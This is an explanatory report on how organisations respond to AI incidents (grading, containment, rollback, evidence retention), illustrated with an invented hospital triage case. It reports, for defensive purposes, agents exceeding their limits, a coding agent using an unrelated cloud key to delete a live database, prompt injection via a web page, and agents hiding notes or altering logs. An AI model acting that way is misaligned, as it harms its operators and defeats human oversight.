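# What must be done after an AI incident: the minimum response steps and how regulators specify them

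## What is an AI incident, and what are the six steps that follow one?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Incident response has six steps. Those who built, sold or ran the system judge how serious the event is, stop the harm, find the cause, repair the system, tell the people concerned and learn from what happened. Computer-security teams have worked in roughly this way for decades, but the practice is new for AI, and governments have only recently begun to write parts of it into law.

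An invented case helps define the terms. A hospital's emergency department uses a tool that reads each new patient's notes and ranks patients by urgency. A software company sells the tool under its own name and built it on an AI laboratory's language model. One Monday night the company installs an update, after which the tool ranks some patients with heart problems too low, mostly older women whose symptoms differ from the textbook ones. On Tuesday a nurse notices that a 70-year-old woman who is grey and sweating is eleventh in the queue. The nurse ignores the ranking and fetches a doctor, and the patient recovers. On Wednesday a similar patient waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage.

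Wednesday's injury is an AI incident as defined by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Tuesday's escape is a near miss, because only the nurse's judgement prevented harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may cause the harm indirectly. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", a term that would also fit the faulty update on Monday night, before it reached any patient.

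A serious incident is one grave enough to trigger legal duties, and each law sets its own threshold. The health criterion in the European Union's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires that someone has died or been seriously harmed. Vietnam's threshold is lower because it also covers the risk of harm. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's English text of the statute, defines a serious incident as an event that "causes or poses a risk of causing significant harm" to health or to one of several other interests. Wednesday's injury would probably qualify under both laws. Tuesday's near miss could qualify under Vietnam's law but would not meet the EU's health criterion.

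The term's meaning is less settled outside the statutes. In *Responding to AI Incidents*, the law firm Mayer Brown quotes OWASP, a software-security organisation, as saying in a July 2025 guide that no widely accepted definition of an AI incident existed. The firm advises companies to be ready whatever the label, but notes that the label often determines who in the company responds, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories. The first covers attacks on the AI system, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm the system causes through misuse or malfunction. The hospital's case falls in the second category, as a malfunction.

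A narrower term, "control incident", applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define it as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits set for it. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's official name for all AI. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The triage tool's failure was not a control incident either, because the tool was doing the job it was given, though badly.

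### Who can do what

Four parties are involved in the hospital's case, and they can take different actions. The AI laboratory is the developer. It controls the training data and the model's internal parameters, so it can change the model itself. The software company is the provider because it puts the tool on the market under its own name. It can rewrite the tool's standing instructions, withdraw the update or stop supplying the product. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system in its own work. It cannot repair the model but can switch the tool off immediately. The nurse is a user, someone who interacts with the system or relies on its output, and she was the first to notice that something was wrong.

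These definitions follow Vietnam's law, which names all four parties and adds a fifth, the affected person. Here that is the patient, who may not know that software placed her in the queue. The EU's Act defines provider and deployer in much the same way, but its list of definitions omits developer and user. The Act uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, whereas in everyday speech the word means whoever runs the system. One company often has several roles. For example, a laboratory that sells its own chatbot is both developer and provider.

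The party best placed to notice a fault often cannot fix it. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, recommends that providers be responsible for the model's robustness and built-in safeguards. "Consumers", meaning application developers and the organisations that use their products, would be responsible for prompts, filtering and detecting incidents. The hospital and the software company would therefore have to find the fault, but might depend on the model's provider, a laboratory with which the hospital has no contract, to fix it.

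### The six steps

1. Assess: establish whether an incident has happened, how grave it is and how many people or systems it touches.
2. Contain: stop the harm from continuing or spreading, usually before anyone knows the cause.
3. Investigate: reconstruct what happened and find the root cause, the condition that someone must remove if the incident is not to recur.
4. Remediate: remove that cause, test the repair, and only then put the system back into use. Sometimes the right repair is to retire it.
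5. Communicate: tell those who must act or who have a right to know, including authorities, other customers and the people harmed.
6. Review: work out why the organisation's safeguards let the incident through, and change them.

The list of six steps is a composite. NIST, NSA and CISA group ten practices into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), and CoSAI has its own five phases. Both start with preparation and monitoring, earlier than the six steps, which begin when somebody notices a possible incident.

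In practice the steps overlap and repeat. On Wednesday afternoon the hospital tells its staff to rank patients by hand, which is containment, and saves the tool's records, which is part of the investigation. It also calls the software company, which finds that thirty other hospitals received the same update. The first assessment, one injured patient at one hospital, was therefore far too low, and the company has to warn the other hospitals before it can explain what went wrong. It restores the previous version. Two days later the engineers discover that the old version also ranked the same kind of patient wrongly, only less often. The update triggered the incident but was not its root cause, so the teams must assess, contain and investigate again.

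Computer-security practice went through a similar change. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's incident-response guidance from its first document in 1991 to the current one of 2025. The previous edition showed incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This worked when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish the work within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which therefore advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them. CoSAI and the three US agencies base their AI guidance on this document, and the agencies want developers to consult their practices continuously.

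### Duties to report and duties to act

Reporting an incident and acting on it are separate duties, and a law may impose either without the other. A company can notify the regulator on time and still leave the faulty tool running. If it repairs the tool overnight but tells nobody, a hospital that has not yet installed the repair will keep relying on the faulty rankings.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from incident response by purpose and timing. Reporting is a formal notice, usually one-way from company to authority, made within a set period after the event to keep the authority informed. Response happens in real time, between internal teams and affected parties, to contain the incident and repair the damage. FMF warns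 governments against assuming that a mandate to report can replace the capacity to respond. It also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, though this warning is partly self-interested because its members would have to meet those deadlines. The OECD's reporting scheme independently supports the first warning. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, but Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) state in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that it offers no specific guidelines on corrective action. A government that adopted only this scheme would collect information about incidents but would not require anyone to stop them.

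Vietnam's Article 12 imposes both duties. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly apply technical measures to rectify, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authority at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and cooperate in the repair. The heavier duty to act thus falls on those who can alter the product. The hospital still cannot simply wait, because the same article makes all four parties responsible for promptly detecting and rectifying incidents that could cause harm.

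The EU's Act and Vietnam's law are binding, while the ten US practices and CoSAI's framework are voluntary. The agencies wrote the US practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, which does not describe a hospital. The voluntary guidance tends to be much more detailed than the law. Vietnam's article requires "technical measures" and leaves the choice of measure open, whereas CoSAI's framework lists which records to copy before anyone touches the system and suggests holding the review within one or two weeks of the incident's resolution. A company can find what it must do in the statute, but will mostly have to rely on voluntary guidance for how to do it.

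In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies and runs practice exercises for AI failures, judges that few organisations are prepared to respond to them, but gives no figures (IQT, 2026). For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and related fields to rank possible security work. The participants ranked frameworks and playbooks for incident response third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. They ranked sharing information and incident reports second for importance.

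### Why AI changes the work

The harm in the hospital's case came from a wrong decision that looked like all the others. The servers ran, the tool answered promptly, no intruder got in, and the company had every right to install its update. An alarm built around NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident would probably not have gone off, because that definition requires unauthorised danger to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a breach of law or policy. CoSAI does count biased results and "drift", a decline in accuracy as incoming data change, among AI incidents. Mayer Brown is more hesitant, and lists a drifting model under "incidents (or issues?)". Such faults don't show until somebody compares many outputs with the truth. One of IQT's exercises starts from this difficulty, with a data scientist finding bias in a tool for detecting faked video after officials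 have relied on it in a geopolitical crisis.

Rerunning a case is a less reliable way to check for a fault in a language model than in ordinary software. CoSAI points out that a language model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions. Suppose the updated tool misplaces this kind of patient one time in twenty, each time independently. An engineer who re-enters the injured woman's notes has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a correct ranking. The chance of ten correct rankings in a row is about 60 per cent, and the engineer would need 59 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. Because a correct rerun proves very little, the record of what the tool produced on Wednesday may be the only direct evidence of the error. This is why CoSAI wants organisations to keep the raw outputs along with the prompts and settings.

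An incident may also have several causes at once. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates system factors, which are choices made in design and development, from contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can reach or a malicious web page it reads. Both can lead to what the paper calls cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands information or decides badly. The paper acknowledges that system and contextual factors are sometimes hard to tell apart. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, says responders should examine models, data, prompts, outputs, the sources a system retrieves from, its permissions to use tools, and its authority to make decisions. The hospital would need to ask whether the laboratory's training data contained too few older women with heart disease, whether the update cut a sentence from the tool's instructions,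 whether the tool was reading an outdated clinical guideline, and whether the department should have let a ranking decide who waits.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes methods for answering such questions as still at an early stage. The information needed is also split among different parties. The hospital has the patients' notes but not the training data, the laboratory has the training data but not the notes, and the software company, which wrote the instructions, may have neither.

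## How is the severity of an AI incident judged, and what does the grade decide?

The hospital has to judge how serious the incident is before anyone has put that scattered information together. It assigns a severity grade, which decides how fast and how strongly people respond. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, uses the grade "P0", which in software engineering usually means the most urgent class. Chinese authorities use numbered levels, and most AI laws set a single threshold.

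### What responders weigh

Six factors affect the grade: the kind of harm, the number of people affected, whether the harm can be undone, whether it is continuing, whether it can spread to other systems, and how likely it is that the AI system contributed. This list combines several sources. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a 2023 OECD report lists the type, severity and reversibility of harm. *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem* adds the number of people affected, the duration and confidence in the measurement. It is a white paper by Wallace and Burnett from a company that sells incident-management software. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, includes whether the incident could affect other AI systems.

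On Wednesday afternoon the hospital knows of one physical injury, which is permanent. The tool is still running, and thirty other hospitals have the same update. The pattern of errors also suggests unequal treatment of older women, a different kind of harm that could be serious even if nobody else is physically injured.

The tool's contribution is harder to judge. The patient waited four hours, but on a crowded afternoon she might have waited three even with a correct ranking. Lawyers usually test for "but-for" causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the tool. Wallace and Burnett recommend starting with that test and then asking whether the AI materially contributed, for example by speeding up the harm or failing to prevent it. The wider test suits grading better because the hospital is deciding whether to act, and who pays can be settled later.

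Near misses need a different measure because they cause no actual harm. Wallace and Burnett suggest that organisations that choose to record hazards as well as harms note the worst credible harm, how likely it was, and what prevented it. For Tuesday's patient, the worst credible harm was death. A hospital that counts only actual harm would not grade Tuesday's near miss and would lose a day's warning.

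### Scales from researchers

Several research groups have turned such criteria into scales, mostly for comparing risks or past incidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. Level 3, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. Wednesday's injury would probably put the triage tool at level 3, where it would stay until the hundredth casualty, so the news about the thirty other hospitals would not change the grade. Levels this wide are reasonable for ranking risks to society but much too coarse for running a response.

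*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) covers an even wider range in six levels, so almost everything that could go wrong in one hospital would fall near the bottom. Its environmental examples run from a local chemical spill to the collapse of the global ecosystem. The ratio between neighboring levels increases up the scale, because the paper assumes that AI's effects can cascade through society.

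*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a dataset that gives each incident a severity profile instead of one overall level. Each profile rates the same ten kinds of harm separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, making 30 ratings for each of 1,498 incidents. The triage tool's profile would show both direct physical harm and differential treatment, whereas a single number would hide one of them. Someone still has to decide which rating governs the duty manager's response, and the usual choice is the most severe one.

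*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks harms by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another. People can often agree on the order even when they don't agree on the size of the differences. But ranks cannot be added or multiplied, so they cannot show whether fifteen minor errors an hour do more harm than switching the system off.

### China's ten categories and four levels

China has an official grading scheme for generative AI services. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted it on 15 September 2025 as part of a guide to emergency response. The guide first sorts incidents by type. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that its ten categories come from GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for cybersecurity incidents. A draft standard for government IT, the Beijing Municipal Administration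 for Market Regulation's *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (2025), lists ten categories on the same basis:

1. Malicious programs, such as viruses and ransomware.
2. Network attacks, including phishing, backdoors and attacks through suppliers.
3. Data security incidents, such as leaks, theft, tampering and the poisoning of data.
4. Information content incidents, including false information, pornography and banned political content.
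5. Equipment and facility failures, including technical faults.
6. Operating violations, such as abuse of permissions and mistaken operation.
7. Security weaknesses, such as network vulnerabilities and faulty configuration.
8. Abnormal behaviour, meaning unusual access or traffic.
9. Force majeure, such as natural disasters.
10. Other incidents.

The categories come from computer security. The triage tool suffered no attack and leaked no data, so its wrong rankings would probably count as a technical fault or as "other". Generated text fits the categories better because false information is listed under content. The seventh category is broader than many definitions of an AI incident because it includes weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone.

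The guide then grades the incident on three factors: how important the affected services and data are, how much the business loses, and how much harm society suffers (MLex, *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*, 2025). The names of the four levels below come from the 2024 draft, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The final guide, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, requires immediate reporting for "Level 3 and above" and routine reporting for less severe incidents. Level 1 is the most severe, as is usual in Chinese emergency plans.

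| Level | Name in the draft | Reporting in the final guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Particularly severe | Immediate |
| 2 | Severe | Immediate |
| 3 | Moderate | Immediate |
| 4 | General | Routine |

These summaries give the three factors but no thresholds for the individual levels. An article on the draft, *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), gives manipulated models or harmful content that disrupts public safety as an example of level 1.

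Related Chinese schemes indicate how officials separate such levels. A December 2023 version of a grading guide for cybersecurity incidents, *网络安全事件分级指南*, puts an incident at the top level if it meets any one of several conditions, including a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information, direct losses of at least 100 million yuan, or a six-hour interruption of critical infrastructure. Illegal content reaches the same level after 100,000 reposts or a million views. Beijing's draft assigns the lowest level, level 4, to an incident that does some damage to individuals or organisations but has essentially no effect on national security, public order, the economy or the public interest.

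If the AI guide sets its thresholds in the same way, China could grade one patient's permanent heart damage as a level 4 incident, subject only to routine reporting, even though it is probably a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. This is because China's factors mostly measure damage to services and society, while the EU's health criterion starts from the individual. Chinese grading sometimes considers individuals too. *数据安全事件分级*, which grades data incidents at banks and insurers, assigns its third level when a leak of sensitive data causes a person harm that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at great cost.

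A European-style legal threshold classifies an incident as either serious or not, which is easier to check afterwards than a choice between four levels. But it gives little guidance on how to respond, because an incident with one death and an incident with fifty are both "serious". Some newer rules combine the two approaches by setting different deadlines for different harms. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

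### What the grade decides

A grade matters only if something different happens at each level. TC260's guide tells providers to prepare separate emergency measures for each category and level of incident, and Werner mentions service suspensions and system adjustments among the possible responses. Beijing's draft is more specific about who takes charge. It contains a model plan for a city bureau, which adds a "self-managed" grade below level 4:

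| Grade | Who leads the response | Who approves the recovery plan |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | The city's information-security authority, with the bureau assisting | The bureau's leading group, then its industry regulator and the city authority |
| Level 4 | The leading group, chaired by the head of the bureau | The leading group |
| Self-managed | The bureau's technical team | No separate approval specified |

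The grade also determines how deep the investigation goes. At level 4 the bureau must check whether its other systems are affected, collect evidence and assess who was responsible. For a self-managed incident the technical team follows the existing plan and reports on its progress. The model plan concerns ordinary government IT, but a hospital could copy its structure. A low grade might let the duty engineer check a sample of rankings during the next shift, while a high one might authorise the senior doctor on duty to switch the tool off without asking the company.

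A single grade cannot guide all of these choices equally well, because the urgency of containment depends on the harm still to come, while the effort owed to those already harmed depends on the harm already done. For example, a tool that injured fifty people last month and has since been retired needs a thorough investigation but no emergency shutdown, while one that has not yet injured anyone may need to be stopped within minutes.

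### A worked example: when to stop the triage tool

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose nobody withdraws the update on Wednesday. By Friday morning, 80 hours after its installation, the tool has ranked 40,000 patients at the thirty-one hospitals, or 500 an hour. The old version ranked 2 per cent of patients wrongly and the new one ranks 5 per cent wrongly, so the update has led to 2,000 errors instead of 800, an increase of about 1,200.

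The hospitals must trace the people affected by those 1,200 extra errors, some of whom may still be at home with an untreated heart condition. In practice they must trace the people affected by all 2,000 errors, because the records don't distinguish the extra errors from those the old version would have made. Each further hour adds 15 extra errors (3 per cent of 500).

Whether to stop the tool depends on the 15 and not on the 1,200, since stopping cannot undo errors already made. If the fault is real, running the tool for another hour adds r × p errors, where r is the number of cases per hour and p is the added error rate. Each error does harm h on average. The company is not yet sure that the fault is real, so the expected harm has to be multiplied by q, the chance that it is. Stopping avoids that harm but costs c per hour, the price of doing without the system. This gives a simple rule:

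**Stop if q × r × p × h exceeds c.**

The number of hours drops out because it multiplies both sides. The harm and the cost must be in the same unit, here dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the fault is real | 0.5 |
| r | Patients ranked per hour | 500 |
| p | Added error rate, if the fault is real | 0.03 |
| h | Average harm per extra error | $2,000 |
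| c | Hourly cost of ranking by hand at all the hospitals | $6,000 |

The expected harm is 0.5 × 500 × 0.03 × $2,000, or $15,000 an hour. That is well above $6,000, so the company should stop the tool without waiting for proof, even though it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the fault is real. Stopping becomes worthwhile once that chance reaches c divided by r × p × h, which is $6,000 divided by $30,000, or 20 per cent.

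The result depends on what replaces the tool. The cost c must include any harm from slower queues. The example also assumes that nurses ranking by hand make no more errors than the old version did. If the company can restore the old version within minutes, c falls almost to zero, and a slight suspicion is enough to justify switching back.

The rule also works for part of a service. Suppose all 15 extra errors fall on a tenth of the patients, older women with certain symptoms. Ranking only those 50 patients an hour by hand might cost $600. If the fault is real, this would still avoid $30,000 of harm, so the narrower step is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 2 per cent. The hospital could have taken this step on Tuesday, after the near miss, if somebody had noticed which patients were at risk.

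#### What the rule leaves out

An average harm of $2,000 per error might mean that every wrongly ranked patient suffers a moderately harmful delay, or that 999 suffer nothing and one dies, with her life valued at $2 million. The rule treats these cases as equal. A hospital may reasonably think the second is worse because death is irreversible. Since a tool switched off on a mistaken suspicion can be back in use the same day, this is an argument for switching it off whenever death or permanent injury is a credible result. But switching it off can also kill. If ranking patients by hand doubles the wait in a full emergency department, the hospital has to compare irreversible harm on both sides.

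Adding everything up also hides who bears the harm. In the example, older women suffer the extra errors, while the saved staff time benefits every patient and the hospitals' budgets. A tool could pass the test for patients as a whole and still be clearly unacceptable for one group, so responders should run the calculation for each group they can identify. The company also has a reason to choose a low value for h, because it loses money by stopping and most of the harm from continuing falls on other people.

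Finally, the rule counts only the errors that the tool makes directly. If another system uses the tool's rankings to assign beds, or engineers use them to train the next version, the errors spread and h is too small.

### Regrading as facts arrive

A first grade is only an estimate. Suppose that on Friday morning the engineers check 200 recent rankings and find ten wrong. That suggests an error rate of 5 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 9 per cent. There could then be between 170 and 2,800 extra errors among the 40,000 patients. The sample is still large enough to show that the error rate has risen, because at the old rate of 2 per cent, fewer than one such sample in a hundred would contain ten or more errors. The company can therefore be nearly certain that it must stop the tool, even though it doesn't yet know how many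 people it must trace.

New facts may affect one part of the response and not another. Turning the tool off stops the 15 errors an hour and ends the emergency, but that alone should not lower the grade, because the 2,000 people still need tracing. The later discovery that the old version made similar mistakes raises the grade, because the affected patients now include everyone the tool ranked before Monday.

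Under Beijing's draft, the bureau must raise the response level if the incident is not under control or requires more people and equipment than the bureau has. Before a response can end, the working group and outside experts must confirm that the incident is contained, that normal service has resumed, and that any knock-on harm is gone. Raising the level is therefore easier than ending the response, which makes sense when a late response does more harm than an unnecessary one.

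### Is early grading just guesswork?

A serious objection to severity grades is that responders assign them when they know least about the incident, so a grade may be little more than a guess. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* acknowledges that the extent of harm can be inherently uncertain, but still recommends recording it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* cites earlier work showing that intangible harms are especially hard to assess and that different reporting schemes can measure them inconsistently. Uncertainty also gives organisations that grade their own incidents room to choose the grade they prefer, and they have good reason to choose a minor one. Under China's guide, a level 4 incident does not have to be reported immediately, and under Beijing's model plan, the city authority does not take over the response to it.

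The worked example answers part of the objection. The company did not need an accurate estimate, because any chance of a fault above 20 per cent led to the same action. A grade only needs to be accurate enough to show which side of a threshold the incident falls on, which is difficult when the incident is close to the threshold.

Default rules help when severity is unclear. In Beijing's model plan, staff who cannot tell how serious an incident is must immediately report the basic facts and a contact person to the bureau's leading group. A rule can also require somebody to confirm or change a provisional grade within a set time, such as four hours. Organisations should record each grade and the reasons for it, so that there is evidence if a manager marks a permanent injury as minor. This follows Wallace and Burnett's advice that organisations be able to show what they knew, when they knew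 it, and why they concluded that an incident was or was not reportable.

These safeguards limit under-grading but do not prevent it. Beijing's default applies only when staff say they are unsure, so it does not catch a bureau that confidently chooses a low grade. A default tied to a visible fact is harder to avoid. For example, any suspected death or permanent injury could start at a high grade, which only someone outside the team that runs the system may lower. This would also produce false alarms. If the hospital switched off its triage tool after every unexpected death in an emergency department, staff would soon stop trusting the alarm, and patients who benefit from the tool would lose it needlessly. A high first grade should therefore require an immediate check by a senior person, and lead to a full shutdown only where the expected harm or the risk of irreversible injury justifies one.

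## How is a faulty AI system stopped without destroying the evidence?

The senior person who makes that check usually has options between a full shutdown and doing nothing. Responders can filter the system's outputs, limit what it may do or who may use it, return it to an earlier version, or cut its access to other systems. Some of these measures change the system, which can erase evidence that investigators need.

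Advice differs on whether to contain the harm or save the evidence first. Microsoft tells responders to prioritise containment, as in any security incident, because a gap in a safety classifier (a program that screens outputs) can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, prioritises saving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. Responders can often do both if they start with a measure that leaves the system unchanged. For example, the hospital can stop the harm without altering the tool by telling its nurses to rank patients by hand.

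### From filters to full shutdown

The table lists measures roughly from mildest to strongest, but the order varies in practice. For example, restoring yesterday's version may disrupt users less than requiring human sign-off for a month.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What it breaks | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter outputs | Provider, or deployer with its own software | Outputs that match a known pattern | Some correct outputs | Someone to handle the blocked cases |
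| Remove a tool or permission | Whoever controls the connection, often the deployer | One kind of action | Every task that needs the tool | Staff who can do the task themselves |
| Restrict users | Provider for accounts, deployer for its own staff | Misuse by certain people, or use in risky cases | Service for people who did nothing wrong | Another route for those shut out |
| Require human sign-off | Deployer, or provider through the product's design | Errors that a reviewer recognises in time | Speed | Enough qualified reviewers |
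| Roll back | Provider for prompts and settings, developer for the model | Faults that the update introduced | Improvements and security fixes in the update | A saved earlier version that still works |
| Revoke access | Owner of the account or key | Everything the system does through that key | Other programs that share the key | A list of what depends on each key |
| Shut down | Deployer at its own site, provider everywhere | All new outputs and actions | Everything that depends on the system | A manual procedure or a second system |

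A filter works only against a fault that someone can describe. The software company could add a rule that moves every grey, sweating patient to the top of the queue, but the next wrongly ranked patient may have only nausea and fatigue.

Removing permissions matters most for agents. NSA (2026) gives three examples of control incidents: agents bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or exploit a vulnerability to gain access. Closing the network connection may stop the first two, but it may not undo the third, because an agent that has already entered another system may still be able to connect through it. With the simpler triage tool, the hospital can withdraw any permission to assign beds and leave the rankings on the screen.

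Human sign-off is practical in the hospital's case. The thirty-one hospitals rank 500 patients an hour between them, or about 16 each. At two minutes a patient, checking takes roughly half of one nurse's time at each hospital. An agent that sends thousands of commands an hour would overwhelm any reviewer. The nurse caught Tuesday's error because she could see the patient. Sign-off also fails if the reviewer sees only the ranking, because she can't tell from that alone whether it is wrong.

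Before anyone can revoke access, somebody must know which accounts and keys the system holds. In slides presented to NIST, Amazon Web Services (2026) recommends assigning a human owner to every "non-human identity", meaning an account or key that software uses to log in to other software. It also recommends written plans that state who revokes each one, how, and how to confirm that the revocation worked. Confirmation matters because a forgotten second key leaves the agent connected. Revocation can also affect far more users than intended. If the AI laboratory cancelled the software company's key, the tool would stop at all thirty-one hospitals at once, including those where nobody had warned the staff.

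A shutdown is only as safe as whatever replaces the system. Under a NIST security control, reproduced in *IR-4 Incident Handling*, organisations decide in advance how they will keep working during each class of incident, including design errors as well as attacks. The options include scaling back the service in an orderly way, shutting down, falling back to manual work and activating a different technology. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, likewise combines minimising damage with keeping the business running. For the hospital, manual work requires a readable copy of the current queue and nurses who still practise ranking without the tool. A department that let the skill lapse would lose a lot by stopping the tool (c in the earlier rule would be high), so it would have a reason to leave a suspect tool running.

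### Why rollback may fail

Rollback quickly replaces the version that caused the harm and keeps the service running, but it does not undo the consequences. By Wednesday, some of the hospital's wrongly ranked patients have gone home, and other systems may have assigned beds based on the rankings.

An AI agent can cause damage that remains after its model is rolled back. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a key to the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not have restored the data. Recovery depends on backups that the agent's keys cannot delete.

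Restoring an earlier version of an agent can also fail because of its stored memory. Many agents write notes to files or databases and read them again in later sessions. If the notes contain a false conclusion or an attacker's hidden command, the restored version will read them too. Engineers therefore have to restore the memory to a date before the incident, which also deletes any useful notes the agent has made since. They should copy the memory first, because the notes may be the best record of how the fault arose. In their October 2026 guidance, the US agencies ask testers to search their systems for places where agents could leave such material. The concern, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, is that agents could leave notes for one another and collaborate on tasks in secret.

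Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot change or shut down the copies people have made. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but each deployer has to replace its own copy, and some never will. Open weights do make investigation easier, because a company that runs its own copy can preserve the exact model and test it for months. A company that uses a model hosted by the developer depends on the developer to keep the old version available.

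Rollback can also fail because the earlier version has the same fault, as it did at the hospital, where the fault was only less frequent. Rollback there cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, which makes it a good emergency measure, but it does not repair the fault.

### What to save first

Restoring the old version on Wednesday might overwrite the new version's instructions and settings, so responders need copies before they change anything. At a minimum, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants organisations to retain the prompts, the outputs, the calls to tools and functions, and the queries that the system sent to its document search. Reconstructing an incident usually takes somewhat more:

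- The model version, meaning the exact release. A laboratory may change the model behind an unchanged product name.
- The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the provider or deployer wrote.
- The settings, including the degree of randomness, the filters and the permissions in force at the time.
- The inputs and outputs, in their raw form and with the time of each.
- The tool calls, with the replies and the account that the system used for each.
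- The retrieved documents, as the system received them. A saved query is a poor substitute, because next week the same search may return a newer clinical guideline.

The hospital, the software company and the laboratory each hold some of these items, and only the laboratory may know which release of the model answered on Wednesday afternoon. The hospital should therefore ask, in its first call to the company, that the company and the laboratory suspend any automatic deletion.

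Saving evidence need not delay containment much. If the company took ten minutes to copy everything while the hospitals kept using the tool, the fault would cause two or three more wrong rankings, at the earlier rate of 15 an hour. Copying after the hospitals switch to manual ranking would add none. The company could also keep the tool running without showing nurses its rankings, so that engineers can compare them with the nurses' decisions.

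This approach doesn't suit an agent that is still acting on other systems. Ending its process may erase its working memory, but leaving it running prolongs the harm. Cutting its network connection and pausing the machine usually preserves more evidence than switching the machine off. The team has to set this up beforehand.

### Why the evidence disappears

Much of the evidence exists only if someone arranged to record it before the incident. Amazon Web Services, which sells logging services, gives this warning and reports that customers lack AI-specific records such as prompt logs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. The warning is sound because rerunning the case is unlikely to reproduce a rare error, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

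Existing records may expire. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post by the small firm Darinor, gives 30 days as the default retention period for OpenAI's programming interface. Suppose the laboratory in the hospital case keeps logs for the same period and nobody else keeps any. At 500 patients an hour, it deletes the records of 12,000 rankings every day. Once the engineers learn that the old version misranked 2 per cent of patients, each day's delay makes about 240 more wrong rankings untraceable.

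Darinor recommends that organisations build their own record in the "harness", the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, because everything worth recording passes through it. The record should go into storage that the agent cannot rewrite. Otherwise an agent with broad permissions could alter or delete the record of its actions, deliberately or while tidying up files.

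Privacy is a reason to log less. A full log of the triage tool would contain a second copy of every patient's notes, which could be stolen or read by curious staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold and how long they hold it. Many customers therefore want "zero data retention", meaning that the model's provider does not store prompts and outputs, with some exceptions.

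In the United States, companies may now need to justify this choice. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI system did and what people instructed and decided around it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum names zero data retention, but creates no new legal duty and requires no particular way of keeping records.

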